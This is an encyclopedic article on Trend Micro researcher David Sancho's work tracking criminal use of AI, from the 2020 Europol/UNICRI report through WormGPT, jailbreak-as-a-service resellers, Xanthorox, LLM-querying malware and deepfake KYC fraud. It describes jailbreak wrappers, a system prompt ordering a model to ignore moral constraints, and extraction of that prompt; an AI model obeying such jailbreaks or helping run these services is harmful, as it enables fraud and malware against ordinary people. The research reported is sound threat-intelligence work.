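# David Sancho on criminal misuse of AI

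## David Sancho and the 2020 report with UNICRI and Europol

David Sancho is a senior threat researcher at the cybersecurity company Trend Micro, where he studies how criminals use new technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). He joined in 2002, according to the speaker biography in RSA Conference's *David Sancho*. His background is in malware, programs that spy on, damage or take control of a computer, and in botnets, networks of infected machines under one criminal's command. *Lessons learned while sinkholing botnets* (Link and Sancho, 2011) describes the practical difficulties of diverting a botnet's traffic to a researcher's own server. Before turning to AI, Sancho had also written with Europol, the European Union's police agency. *Cashing in on ATM Malware* (Sancho, Huq and Michenzi, 2017), whose co-author Michenzi worked at Europol's European Cybercrime Centre, surveys attacks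 on cash machines.

Sancho regularly writes about AI with Vincenzo Ciancaglini, also of Trend Micro, who co-wrote at least eight of the 22 articles listed in *David Sancho*, TrendAI's index of Sancho's work. Trend Micro (2026) named its business-security arm TrendAI in March 2026, so the same researchers now publish under that name.

Much of their evidence comes from the criminal underground, meaning the forums, marketplaces and Telegram channels where criminals trade tools, data and services. Much of this trade is crime-as-a-service, in which people with technical skills sell or rent them to people without, so a fraudster who cannot program can still rent spam software or ready-made malware. Since 2023, criminals there have been interested mainly in large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that write prose and code on request, such as the models behind ChatGPT. In 2020, before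 ChatGPT existed, "AI" in a discussion of crime mostly meant narrower machine learning, in which a program learns one task, such as recognising faces or filtering spam, from many examples.

### Authors, workshop and definitions

Sancho's work on the subject began with *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, a report released on 19 November 2020 by Trend Micro, the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) and Europol. Its seven authors were Ciancaglini, Craig Gibson and Sancho of Trend Micro, Odhran McCarthy and Maria Eira of UNICRI, and Philipp Amann and Aglika Klayn of Europol's European Cybercrime Centre. They combined their organisations' own material with contributions from a March 2020 workshop, whose participants came from an international police taskforce on cybercrime, the International Criminal Court and the advisory groups of Europol's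 centre. They recall in the conclusion that the project began with the question of whether anyone had actually seen criminals abusing AI.

*Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes malicious use from malicious abuse. Use means employing AI to commit a crime, for instance to automate an attack or improve malware, and abuse means attacking or subverting somebody else's AI system. In one example of abuse, an attacker plays a recorded command through a loudspeaker that its owner has left exposed to the internet, and the smart assistant in the same room obeys. The two call for different defences, since only abuse can be countered by making the attacked AI system more robust. The report does not keep to the terms very strictly. Its section on malware that sends work to rented AI services is titled "Abusing AI Cloud Services", although by the report's own definition this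 would be use.

The report also separates present misuse from future misuse. "Present" covers anything with documented cases or research behind it, including misuse demonstrated only in a laboratory. "Future" covers possibilities for which no evidence or literature existed yet.

### The search for AI in malware

Most of the report's examples of AI in malware are demonstrations of this kind. At the 2017 Black Hat security conference, researchers presented AVPASS, a tool that works out what an antivirus program looks for and disguises Android malware accordingly. They ran more than 5,000 disguised samples through VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus engines, and no engine flagged any of them.

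DeepLocker, which IBM researchers presented in 2018, is more intricate. Malware aimed at one victim usually contains a check for whether it has reached the right machine, and an analyst who finds the check learns whom the attacker was after. DeepLocker hides the check in a neural network, a model made up of large tables of numbers that are very hard to interpret. The network takes in attributes of the machine it is on, such as its software, its location, and even sound and video, and outputs a decryption key rather than a yes or no. The key is correct only on the target machine, so the harmful part stays encrypted on any other, including an analyst's test computer.

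The report concludes from studies like these that criminals are "already taking steps" to broaden their use of AI. The studies do not establish this, because academics and security companies built the tools, which show only that the techniques work. The report has more direct evidence on whether criminals had adopted any of the techniques, because Trend Micro's researchers investigated that question.

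The researchers looked in two places, starting with malware files. They chose three popular kits for building machine-learning programs: TensorFlow (with its companion Keras), PyTorch and RapidMiner. For each they wrote detection rules in YARA, a standard language for describing patterns in files. The TensorFlow rule matched a copyright line, certain folder names or the project's web address. The PyTorch rule matched the command that loads the library in a Python program, and the RapidMiner rule matched the product's name inside a Java archive. They then ran the rules over VirusTotal's stored files and kept only matches that antivirus engines had flagged as malicious. The main text gives the threshold as at least two engines, while the rules in the appendix require more than two. The first attempts turned up several files, all false alarms, and refined rules found nothing.

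The researchers also looked for signs of AI use in network traffic, since malware could send machine-learning work to a cloud service instead of carrying the program itself. They listed the AI services of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Yandex and others, each of which has recognisable web addresses. They searched for these addresses in two of Trend Micro's collections: records of how known malware samples behave, and anonymised reports of connections that malicious software had made on customers' machines. Again they found nothing. They suggest this may be because cloud AI gets expensive at scale and because an account with a cloud provider could expose the person behind it.

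The search found no malware that used AI, but the report says that nobody can prove for certain that none exists, and that developers may be using AI in ways that analysts cannot see. The limits of the search support this caution. Malware writers commonly compress or encrypt their programs, which would hide the readable strings of text that the file rules depend on. The PyTorch rule printed in the appendix covers only Python source files, although the main text describes a search of compiled programs as well. The traffic search would have missed a criminal who ran a model on a private server. The biggest gap is that no search of this design could detect AI used beforehand, say to test which wording gets past a spam filter, because the finished malware need not contain any trace of it.

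The finding covers only malware that openly carried the common machine-learning kits or openly called the big cloud services. In 2020, such malware was rare enough that one of the larger security companies could not find a single example. The joint announcement from UNICRI (2020) had a different emphasis. In it, Martin Roesler, who led Trend Micro's forward-looking threat research, said that cybercriminals "have always been early adopters of the latest technology" and that AI was no exception. His examples were password guessing, voice cloning and breaking CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. None of these is malware, and all three come from the part of the report about the underground.

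### What the underground had on offer

The clearest commercial product was XEvil 4.0, a program that solves CAPTCHAs with a neural network. Sellers on Russian-language forums rented it out for 4,000 rubles a week (about US$54 at the time) or 10,000 rubles a month (about US$136). Its customers were people who wanted to open accounts or post comments in bulk. The report repeats the claim that XEvil could beat the CAPTCHAs of the Russian company Yandex but includes no independent test.

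AI-assisted password guessing was further from the market. Cracking tools such as HashCat take a list of common passwords, generate variations on each ("p4ssw0rd" for "password") and check them against a stolen, scrambled password. A machine-learning system can study millions of leaked passwords and learn which variations people choose. According to the report, PassGAN, an academic system published in 2019, matched 51% to 73% more passwords than HashCat alone. The report also describes a February 2020 forum post that pointed to free software for deriving such variation rules from 1.4 billion leaked credentials. Another post, a collection of free hacking tools, included a program that learns how people update an old password, from "hello123" to "h@llo123" and then "h@llo!23".

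Forum users also asked how to build "aimbots", game cheats that recognise targets on the screen and aim at them automatically. The authors link this interest to the prize money in professional gaming. A seller on the forum Nulled advertised a bot that impersonates many Spotify listeners at once. It mixes in other songs that a human listener might plausibly choose, so that Spotify does not notice which artist's play count it is inflating. Other threads dealt with fake Instagram followers, cryptocurrency trading, a tool that finds a person's social media accounts by matching profile photos, and a voice-cloning program.

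The authors described the number of such discussions as "not significant yet", and the individual items vary a lot in strength as evidence. One is a single request for help on the dark-web forum Torum, from someone who wanted to run DeepExploit, a research tool that learns which known attack to try against a given server. The trading bot had a page on the code-sharing site GitHub that had seen little activity since April 2019, and trading cryptocurrency with a bot is not a crime in itself. XEvil and the Spotify bot are stronger cases, because both had a price and so presumably some customers. Both also automate a dull task that a criminal needs done thousands of times and in which a single failure matters little.

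### The future scenarios

The second half of the report describes what criminals might do next. Some scenarios extend existing practice slightly, and others require technology that was hardly in use at the time. The report gives no probabilities and few dates for them.

The report gives its most developed economic reasoning for automating scam conversations. It argues that an email fraudster's main expense is people, because somebody has to correspond with every potential victim, and most never pay. A model trained on scammers' large stores of old correspondence could recognise and answer the usual replies, and sort the gullible from the sceptical. Automating only the first three exchanges would bring most of the saving, and a person could then take over the promising cases. The report compares this to automating the first level of a company's technical support. It applies the same logic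 to bulk phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or bank details), where software could track which emails people open and which links they follow, drop address lists that no longer work, and rewrite messages that fail.

They expected much of this to be sold as crime-as-a-service. Building an AI tool takes expertise and training data, which are expensive at the outset, but a developer can recover the cost by selling the tool to many customers.

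The scenarios about written text are based on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in June 2020. The authors described it as a "text synthesis technology" with over 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), ten times as many as its closest competitor, and wrote that in terms of impact it could be "the next deepfake". They thought criminals could use it to write convincing phishing messages and spam in less widely spoken languages. It could also imitate a particular person's style from a few samples, which would help a fraudster pose as a chief executive in emails to the accounts department. Because GPT-3 could turn a plain description of a program into working code, the authors thought it might bring on a new generation of "script kiddies", people who mean harm, know little and rely on ready-made tools.

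That passage is one of the more notable in the report, given what came later. *Hype vs. Reality*, an August 2023 article by Sancho and Ciancaglini, states that the report came out one week after GPT-3 was announced. The gap was about five months, from June to November 2020. The error makes the report look more prompt than it was, though it still came out two years before ChatGPT.

The report makes two main forecasts about malware itself. The first is malware that uses language technology to search a victim's documents. Criminals already had programs that searched documents, but these followed crude fixed rules and could look only for patterns such as strings of digits that resemble a phone number. Software that understands what a name or number refers to would let an attacker take only the emergency contacts of a company's senior managers, for example. The second forecast is AI-supported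 ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The report starts from WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 attacks that spread across the world by copying themselves from machine to machine. It describes a possible successor that also selects its targets, tries combinations of techniques to break in, and switches off the defences it meets. The report treats attacks on city administrations and critical infrastructure as the greatest concern, since ransomware gangs were already attacking whole municipalities.

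The report moves from the use of AI to the abuse of it when it discusses self-driving cars and drones. Its evidence comes from experiments and art. In one field test, researchers stuck a small piece of black tape on a 35-mile-per-hour sign, and the car's image recognition read it as 85 in 58% of trials. The artist James Bridle drew a circle of salt on the ground with a broken line outside and a solid line inside, so that a car that obeys road markings could drive in but not out. In February 2020 another artist, Simon Weckert, pulled a cart with 99 switched-on phones through German streets, and Google Maps registered a traffic jam and redirected drivers. The report combines these techniques into schemes for blocking a city centre during a bank robbery or a terrorist attack. It claims that fewer than one autonomous vehicle in a hundred would be enough, but gives no calculation. A thief could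 steal a delivery drone's parcel by taking over the drone's mobile connection or luring it down with a false landing mark, and a smuggler might swap the cargo and send the drone on.

Weckert's cart is the best of this evidence because it fooled a working system with ordinary equipment. But like most of the car and drone scenarios, it lacks a way to make money. A traffic jam could help a bank robber, but bank robbers are few and have cheaper ways to cause one. The report goes further still with insect-sized drones that recognise a face and carry a gram of explosive. It says it is "safe to assume" that criminals will soon have them.

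The remaining scenarios include manipulation of automated stock trading, false sensor data that misleads a company's AI systems, face paint that defeats facial recognition, and cloned voices and faked video used to get past a bank's identity checks. The report closes with a case study of deepfakes, AI-made recordings and images that pass for a real person.

### The recommendations and what became of them

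Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol sort their advice into five groups:

- AI for good: use AI against crime, and exchange good practice at public meetings.
- Further research: assess future threats, keep a running map of them, and rank them so that the response can follow the ranking.
- Secure AI design: build security and privacy into AI systems from the start, test them in controlled environments, set technical standards, and adopt a human-centred approach such as the EU's framework for trustworthy AI.
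- Policy: tone down politically loaded rhetoric about AI in cybersecurity, write rules that do not depend on a particular technology, hold public debates about individual rights, and put police use of AI under ethical guidelines and effective oversight.
- Outreach: form partnerships between the public and private sectors, set up expert groups, and teach the public about AI threats. The example for the last of these is a web series by Trend Micro.

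Most of this is too general to verify whether it happened. No one can measure the de-escalation of rhetoric, and the report does not specify who should de-escalate it. The exceptions, mainly in the design group, name particular institutions whose later work is on record.

On technical standards, they pointed to a working group on securing AI at ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. In October 2023 ETSI (2023) turned it into a full technical committee, because a group of the old type could not work on standards that the European Commission formally requests. In January 2026 ETSI (2026) released EN 304 223, a European standard with 13 security principles that cover an AI system from design to retirement. The risks it addresses include data poisoning, which means planting false material in a system's training data and is close to the report's scenario of false sensor data.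 According to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's remit covers both attacks on AI and attacks that use AI, which roughly matches the report's distinction between abuse and use. EN 304 223 deals with attacks on AI, and a planned companion report on generative AI will cover deepfakes and disinformation.

In 2020, the EU framework for trustworthy AI was a set of non-binding ethics guidelines. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, came into force on 1 August 2024, but its central obligations have been delayed. According to the law firm analysis in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that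 the delay was partly meant to ensure companies have the necessary technical standards before the requirements apply. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists law enforcement among the high-risk uses with the 2027 deadline. The report advised police to use more AI under effective oversight, but the European rules meant to provide some of that oversight do not yet apply.

None of this is evidence that the report had influence. The ETSI group and the ethics guidelines both existed before November 2020, and the authors cited them as efforts worth supporting. The authors visibly carried out only one of their recommendations, the running map of threats, when Sancho and Ciancaglini went back to the forums in 2023 to find out what criminals were doing with ChatGPT.

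## Criminal chatbots, from WormGPT to Xanthorox

Sancho and Ciancaglini published their findings in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. They concluded that generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request) had not disrupted the criminal underground the way it had disrupted the technology industry. Criminals were curious about it. Hack Forums, a large English-language forum, had opened a section called "Dark AI", but most conversations there were about getting around ChatGPT's refusals or asking for a criminal substitute. Sancho and Ciancaglini found no meaningful discussion of image generators, or of models such as Llama that people can run on their own machines.

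Criminals used ChatGPT much as other programmers did. Malware writers asked it for short pieces of code, which they built into larger programs. On the forum Cracked.io, one user offered a bot that inflates play counts on SoundCloud and claimed that ChatGPT had written nearly all of it, piece by piece. Sancho and Ciancaglini also report that the developer of GoMailPro, a program that criminals mainly use to send spam, claimed on 17 April 2023 that customers could draft their messages with ChatGPT inside the program. They and their co-authors had forecast this use of language models in 2020.

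### WormGPT

ChatGPT had drawbacks for criminals because it refused openly malicious requests and its maker could see who was asking. In March 2023, a Hack Forums user called "Last" announced WormGPT, a chatbot that would have neither drawback. It went on sale in June at €100 a month or €550 a year, with a private installation for €5,000. Tom's Hardware's *WormGPT Might Become Hackers' New Best Imaginary Friend* gives the same yearly price but a monthly price of €60. Last told customers that WormGPT was its own system, not an interface to ChatGPT.

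Krebs on Security (2023), the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, traced Last to a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, who agreed to an interview. He said that WormGPT used GPT-J 6B, a freely available model from 2021 with six billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as GPT-3. He also said that roughly 200 customers had paid. Revenue would have been modest for a product that newspapers were treating as a new class of weapon: €20,000 if each customer bought a single month at €100, or €110,000 if each paid the yearly price.

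By the time of the interview, the programmer was trying to make WormGPT respectable. He had blocked questions about ransomware and financial crime, among other subjects, and was working on blocking fraudulent business emails. But in late July he was still telling forum users that WormGPT could write malware most antivirus programs would miss. On 8 August 2023, the day Krebs published the interview, he ended sales and blamed media attention.

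Sancho and Ciancaglini judged WormGPT "most likely" the only real custom model mentioned on Hack Forums. Unlike its rivals, it had a known base model, a development period of about three months and a developer who answered questions about it. But they report no test of their own, so their judgment relies mainly on what the developer said. SlashNext, a security company, tried WormGPT and got a persuasive email asking an employee to pay a fake invoice. This showed that the product worked, but not which model produced the text.

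Calling WormGPT "custom" also needs some qualification. At most, its developers had fine-tuned GPT-J, which means training the existing model further on material they never disclosed. The developer told Krebs that WormGPT had "no difference from any other uncensored AI", apart from its large dataset. When he announced its closure, he called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

### FraudGPT and the other imitators

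Other sellers followed within weeks. On 22 July 2023 a Telegram channel called Cashflow Cartel began to advertise unnamed AI services for US$90 a month and claimed more than 3,000 successful users. Five days later the advertisements included product names. The channel's administrator claimed to be only a reseller and never explained how the products differed. By August all the products had disappeared from the channel.

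| Product | Advertised price | Sancho and Ciancaglini's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | €100 a month | Probably a real custom model |
| FraudGPT | US$90 a month | Probably a wrapper |
| DarkBARD | US$100 a month | Probably a wrapper |
| DarkBERT | US$110 a month | Probably a wrapper |
| DarkGPT | US$200 once | Probably a script that sends jailbreak prompts to ChatGPT |
| XXXGPT | US$90 a month | Possibly fake |
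| Evil-GPT | US$10 | Apparently a wrapper around ChatGPT |

A wrapper is a program that passes a customer's questions to someone else's model. Sancho and Ciancaglini suspected that the Cashflow Cartel products were wrappers that used stolen accounts to send questions to ChatGPT or Google's Bard, along with a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer what it would normally refuse.

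They reasoned partly from cost. WormGPT had taken a team months to build, but one channel was offering four systems at once, each of which would have needed its own development and computing budget. They also looked for proof that the products worked and found only the seller's promotional material and demonstration videos. DarkGPT's single payment was another reason for doubt, because someone who runs a model has to pay for computing every time a customer uses it.

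Cost makes it unlikely that four models were developed separately, but it does not rule out a single fine-tuned model under four names, which would have been much cheaper. The lack of any independent demonstration is therefore the better reason for doubt, though it is consistent with either a wrapper or an outright scam.

A BreachForums user who claimed to have tried Evil-GPT wrote that it needed an OpenAI key, the code that lets a program use OpenAI's models at the account holder's expense. Another user said the tool might still be a bargain at US$10 if it came with working jailbreaks and a key that did not lead back to the buyer. Sancho and Ciancaglini agreed, and expected services of this kind to become a business.

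### Sophos's reading of the same forums

Sophos, another security company, was studying the subject independently and learned of Trend Micro's article while writing up its own results. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs* covers two fairly professional Russian-language forums, Exploit and XSS, and two English-language ones, Breach Forums and Hack Forums. On two of the four, Sophos counted fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a comparable period.

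The researchers found eight chatbots in addition to WormGPT and FraudGPT. They also found that many forum users doubted the chatbots, and some called WormGPT and FraudGPT scams. Somebody who tried the XXXGPT demonstration found that it still refused to write malware. Stolen ChatGPT accounts were also on sale, especially on Breach Forums, which makes Sancho and Ciancaglini's theory about the wrappers more plausible. The administrator of XSS used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to set up a chatbot for members, but it declined to help with an attack tool and recommended ethical hacking instead.

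Sophos's findings also suggest that criminals were talking about AI much more than they were building with it. But the two companies' evidence overlaps, because both read XSS, Hack Forums and Breach Forums, and in some cases the same advertisements. Neither could see what criminals did in private, and Sophos warned that its four forums did not represent criminals in general.

Sancho and Ciancaglini differ more with Sophos on beginners. They wrote that ChatGPT had "tremendously lowered" the bar to becoming a cybercriminal, since people could now request malware in plain English. Sophos saw beginners try this and often fail because they could not get past the refusals or understand the errors in the code they received. The malware that users shared was mostly in Python, and none of it was new or sophisticated. Sancho and Ciancaglini's own example of the SoundCloud bot supports Sophos's findings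 more than it supports their conclusion, because the bot's maker still had to put the pieces together.

Skilled criminals worried instead that their generated code could be used against them. One Exploit user suspected that Microsoft might use customers' generated code to improve its antivirus products, and would touch ChatGPT only "with heavy gloves". Sophos has since repeated its analysis and found hackers who feared losing work to AI, according to *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026).

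### Jailbreak-as-a-service

The business that Sancho and Ciancaglini had expected existed by the spring of 2024. They named it "jailbreak-as-a-service" in TrendAI's *Back to the Hype*, published that May. A buyer gets an anonymous connection to a commercial chatbot (usually ChatGPT), a promise of privacy, and a jailbreak that the seller replaces whenever the chatbot's maker blocks the old one. These replacements are the reason to charge for a service instead of selling a prompt once. The buyer is hidden from OpenAI but has to trust the seller.

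Sellers of EscapeGPT and LoopGPT openly advertised jailbroken access to OpenAI's models. LoopGPT's maker built it on FlowGPT, a legitimate site where users choose a model and write standing instructions for it, so it did not need its own website.

BlackhatGPT's sellers presented it as a new criminal model and published videos of it writing malicious code and scam scripts. One video showed a web address. The researchers connected to it and found an interface that added a jailbreak to each question and sent both to OpenAI. This is stronger evidence than they had for most of the 2023 products, which they had to assess from prices, dates and the absence of proof.

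The researchers still thought FraudGPT might be a scam. Its advertisement now gave the size of its training dataset, but they saw no evidence for the figure. A second hacking toolkit, Predator, had followed GoMailPro in adding ChatGPT to its message editor. The researchers considered translation one of the most disruptive uses of LLMs, because it let criminal groups work in countries where language had previously kept them out. The same article covers the first commercial deepfake services.

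Nobody had made another serious attempt at a custom model. The authors argued that training a foundation model (a large general-purpose model built from scratch) costs too much when jailbreaks still work. But WormGPT's developers had started from a free foundation model instead of building their own, and the authors acknowledged that fine-tuning was getting cheaper, so a successor remained possible. The more convincing part of their explanation is that criminals could already rent something better.

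Less than three months later, on 30 July 2024, Sancho and Ciancaglini reported in *Surging Hype* that WormGPT and DarkBERT were back on sale. WormGPT came in "original", "advanced" and "ultimate" versions, but the sellers did not explain the differences. The researchers could not tell whether anyone from the first project was involved. New products included DarkGemini, which could process pictures, and TorGPT, whose seller claimed that it could also generate them. Sancho and Ciancaglini still had not seen an actual criminal LLM, and thought that most of the products were either jailbreak services or scams.

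Sancho and Ciancaglini's language had become more dramatic than their findings. They open the article by describing criminal abuse of generative AI as "developing at a blazing pace", but conclude that demand for criminal LLMs is growing "slowly but steadily". The faster pace applies mainly to deepfakes. Barcelona led with the "blazing pace" in *Cybercriminal abuse of generative AI on the rise*. The remarks by Sancho and Ciancaglini in that story come from their article, not from new comments to the press.

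### What the team found in Xanthorox

The researchers were able to examine Xanthorox properly. Its developer announced it on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and advertised it on darknet forums from February 2025. He claimed to have built his own models and to run them on his own servers, without help from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A subscription cost US$300 a month, payable only in cryptocurrency, and an advanced package cost US$2,500 a year. He also had a public website, a YouTube channel with tutorials and a GitHub page, and insisted that the product was for legitimate security research.

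Early press coverage of Xanthorox was alarmed. Abdullahi, in *Xanthorox AI*, called it "autonomous, scalable, and customizable" and saw it as the start of a new era of threats. For *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, published in November 2025, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo instead gave it the kinds of tasks a working criminal might have.

It did well at programming. The team asked for a small program that launches an attacker's code while avoiding some of the behaviour that security software looks for, and for a tool that scrambles JavaScript so that analysts cannot easily read it. Both worked as requested and came with clear comments and instructions. The team reports only a few such tasks and no side-by-side test with an ordinary chatbot, so it is hard to say how much a subscriber gains.

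Xanthorox was a poor source of information. Turning on the interface's switch for internet access produced an error message, so the chatbot could not research a target, summarise a criminal forum or help with recently discovered security flaws. It had no stolen card numbers or passwords, although it offered to write code for sorting through stolen data. The team did not ask for phishing pages, because the developer threatened to close the account of anyone who did. They also could not test Agentex, a separate product that supposedly turns a description of malware into a finished program.

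To find out what was behind the interface, the researchers asked Xanthorox for its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user's question. It supplied them readily, and repeated attempts produced the same text. The instructions were to ignore moral constraints and behave as a flirtatious woman. The researchers could not see how the flirting would help a criminal, but the attempt to jailbreak the model by telling it to ignore moral constraints suggested that it was someone else's. A developer would have little need to jailbreak his own model, and uncensored models are available free on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models.

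When the team asked Xanthorox which model it was, it repeatedly named Gemini Pro, which runs only on Google's infrastructure. The team sent its findings to Google, which confirmed that Xanthorox had been "accessing our models in clear violation" of its rules on prohibited use.

Google's confirmation settles the matter, because a chatbot's statements about itself are unreliable. Some of the team's more detailed conclusions have no such support. They inferred the version, Gemini Pro 1.0, from the amount of text Xanthorox claimed it could handle at once, but did not explain the inference. They also concluded from Xanthorox's description of its training data that its developer had fine-tuned it only to remove restrictions and add the persona. That description closely matched the system prompt and may just have repeated it. They did not rule out that the service used several companies' models.

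Sancho and colleagues suggest that this dependence on Google explains the product's weaknesses. A seller of jailbroken access has to avoid the supplier's notice, and web searches of criminal sites or very specific malicious requests would make detection more likely. Trend Micro has a commercial interest in this explanation, since it sells a product that filters such requests and the article recommends it. The researchers still considered Xanthorox useful for writing malicious code, but thought the price made sense only for someone who valued the promised privacy, which nobody could verify.

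### The market at the end of 2025

Ciancaglini and Sancho included these findings in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, their review of 2025. Trend Micro published it on 28 January 2026, according to the company's *Security News*. The same summary appears in Trend Micro's *Research and Analysis* under the review's earlier title, *They Don't Build the Gun, They Sell the Bullets*.

They found that the market had settled down, as new brands no longer appeared every week and a few sellers had lasted. Nearly all the lasting business was jailbreak-as-a-service, and they knew of no home-grown model running on criminals' own infrastructure. KawaiiGPT, a free program on GitHub, passed questions to commercial models including DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2. DevilGPT was mostly a collection of other people's AI tools.

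WormGPT had become a name that anyone could use. One group of sellers sought investment in a "next-generation" model and claimed on a website to have US$3 million from 147 backers, a figure that Ciancaglini and Sancho doubted. In 2026, the security company Rapid7 examined later versions and found that they shared no code with the original and were often wrappers around commercial models.

Commenting on the review, Sancho said, "The 2026 outlook is not apocalyptic but it's incremental" (quoted in Tarre, 2026, *AI crime matures as jailbreak, malware & deepfakes grow*). He added that such quiet progress makes criminal networks harder to disrupt.

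Products from later in 2026 mostly fit the pattern. Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot that anyone can find through Google, is advertised as having "no filters, no guardrails". Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that researchers at ThreatDown found it resells jailbroken access to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Markovic (2026) writes in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* that Sophos found another subscription service, Luciferus, on a hacking forum and reported that it could generate malware.

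Researchers disagree somewhat about whether criminals have their own models. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* reports that some have used uncensored LLMs and even custom-built ones. Ciancaglini and Sancho knew that uncensored models were free to download, but considered them weaker than a jailbroken Gemini. Their survey of the underground also favours products with a seller, and would probably miss people who download a model for their own use, because they have no reason to advertise it.

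Academic testing gives another reason to doubt the advertisements. Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University Bloomington studied services that generate malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites. The services were mostly not very effective, according to *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*, though a service may not need a high success rate to find customers.

### Malware that queries an AI model

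In 2020, Trend Micro searched for malware that used AI services and found none. Five years later, Ciancaglini and Sancho listed five programs that request code from a language model while running.

| Malware | What it requests | Model |
|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | Ransomware, or code for controlling the computer remotely | OpenAI's, over the internet |
| LameHug | Code that finds information and sends it out | One hosted on Hugging Face |
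| PromptLock | Ransomware that differs with each infection | An OpenAI model downloaded to the victim's computer |
| PROMPTFLUX | Changes to its own code that help it avoid detection | Google's Gemini |
| QUIETVAULT | Code that searches for more data worth stealing | Gemini or Anthropic's Claude |

MalTerminal may be the oldest. Researchers at SentinelLabs described it in September 2025, but it contacts an OpenAI address that the company marked as obsolete in November 2023, so its author presumably wrote it before then.

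The list is weaker evidence of criminal adoption than its length suggests. PromptLock, which the security company ESET found and reported as ransomware, was an academic demonstration from New York University. PROMPTFLUX looked unfinished, with some features switched off. LameHug did reach Ukrainian state agencies, but Ukraine's computer emergency team attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, an espionage group with suspected links to the Russian army. Ciancaglini and Sancho also distinguished state-backed groups from ordinary criminals when they discussed a suspected Chinese espionage campaign that had used Claude. State-backed groups have money and particular targets, so it is hard to infer from their methods what an ordinary fraudster needs or can manage.

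The two authors doubted that many criminals would adopt the technique. Malware that queries a commercial model has to carry a key to the service, and once the AI company discovers the attack, it can disable every copy by cancelling the key. PromptLock avoids this by downloading the model, but each infection then requires an 11-gigabyte download, which the victim's security team is likely to notice. An attacker could keep supplying new keys, though the company would then examine the requests more closely.

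Unpredictability is a further problem. If a criminal has 100 infected computers each request code for the same attack, the model may return 100 different programs, some of which fail to run. Conventional malware does the same thing on every machine, and its developer can test it beforehand. The authors therefore thought the most realistic use was as an optional extra in an otherwise ordinary botnet.

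## Deepfakes and AI-enabled fraud

Criminals have found more use for deepfakes than for malware that queries a language model. A cloned voice or false face only has to convince one person, or one automated identity check, for a few minutes. In 2020, though, Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol had so few criminal examples that they used part of their case study on deepfakes to try to explain why there were not more.

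### The 2020 case study

At the time, one common way to swap faces in a video used autoencoders, neural networks that compress a picture into a few features, such as the positions of the eyes and mouth, and then rebuild it. The maker trains one compressor on pictures of two people and a separate rebuilder for each person. Passing a picture of person A through the shared compressor and then through person B's rebuilder produces B's face with A's expression. The software repeats this for every frame. The method usually needed many pictures, although some online services could work with 250.

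The clearest case of fraud that Sancho and his co-authors describe involved only audio. In March 2019, the head of a British energy firm transferred nearly £200,000 to a Hungarian bank account after a caller used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice. The security company Symantec knew of three successful attacks of this kind, including that one. Other criminals, without using AI, reused audio from a public interview with a former director of Europol to demand €10,000. The scheme came to light when the victim phoned Europol to ask about getting the money back.

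Most deepfakes had nothing to do with fraud. The company Deeptrace found 15,000 deepfake videos online in September 2019, and 96% were pornographic. Sancho and his co-authors suggested three reasons why criminals had been slow to adopt the technology. Somebody usually exposed the fakes quickly. Making convincing ones required skilled people whom criminals would struggle to hire. And older methods were cheaper, easier and probably more effective.

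The short life of fakes explains less than skill and cost do. A short life matters for a political video that millions of people watch, but the caller in the energy firm case only had to fool one man for the length of a phone call. Skill and cost were real obstacles, and the authors expected both to shrink as the tools improved.

Their scenarios for the near future included extortion with fabricated compromising videos, perhaps combined with ransomware. They also expected offenders to use false identities to approach children online and to make sexual images of minors for blackmail. Another scenario was an underground market in deepfake tools and made-to-order fakes, which some sellers already offered at modest prices. The study also describes an early form of identity fraud, the "morphed" passport photo, which blends two similar faces so that both people can use the same passport.

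### From made-to-order fakes to cheap software

In August 2023, Sancho and Ciancaglini still thought deepfake video was too expensive for criminals. Someone with the right computer could make a passable fake fairly quickly, but one indistinguishable from reality could take many hours of professional editing. No repeatable crime paid enough to cover that work. They cited researchers at the security company Intel 471, who had examined underground video products that spring and found none of the samples completely convincing. Voices were much easier to fake, so Sancho and Ciancaglini expected criminals to adopt audio deepfakes much sooner.

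By May 2024, TrendAI was reporting "proper criminal offerings". Sellers ran Telegram groups that resembled artists' portfolios, with price lists and samples that usually showed celebrities. The 2020 study and Intel 471 had already mentioned deepfakes for sale, so the change was mainly in the quality and organisation of the trade.

Some sellers specialised in beating KYC ("know your customer") checks, which banks and cryptocurrency exchanges use to confirm that a new customer is a real person. The customer often has to send a photo of themselves holding an identity card. The seller takes a stolen card and generates a picture of a made-up person who matches it, holding the card. Some sellers guaranteed success at particular exchanges.

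Know-your-customer (KYC) fraud gave criminals a repeatable business in deepfakes, which Sancho and Ciancaglini had found to be missing in 2023. Fake video could not yet fool people who knew the subject well, but this was not a problem for KYC fraud because nobody at a cryptocurrency exchange has met the new customer.

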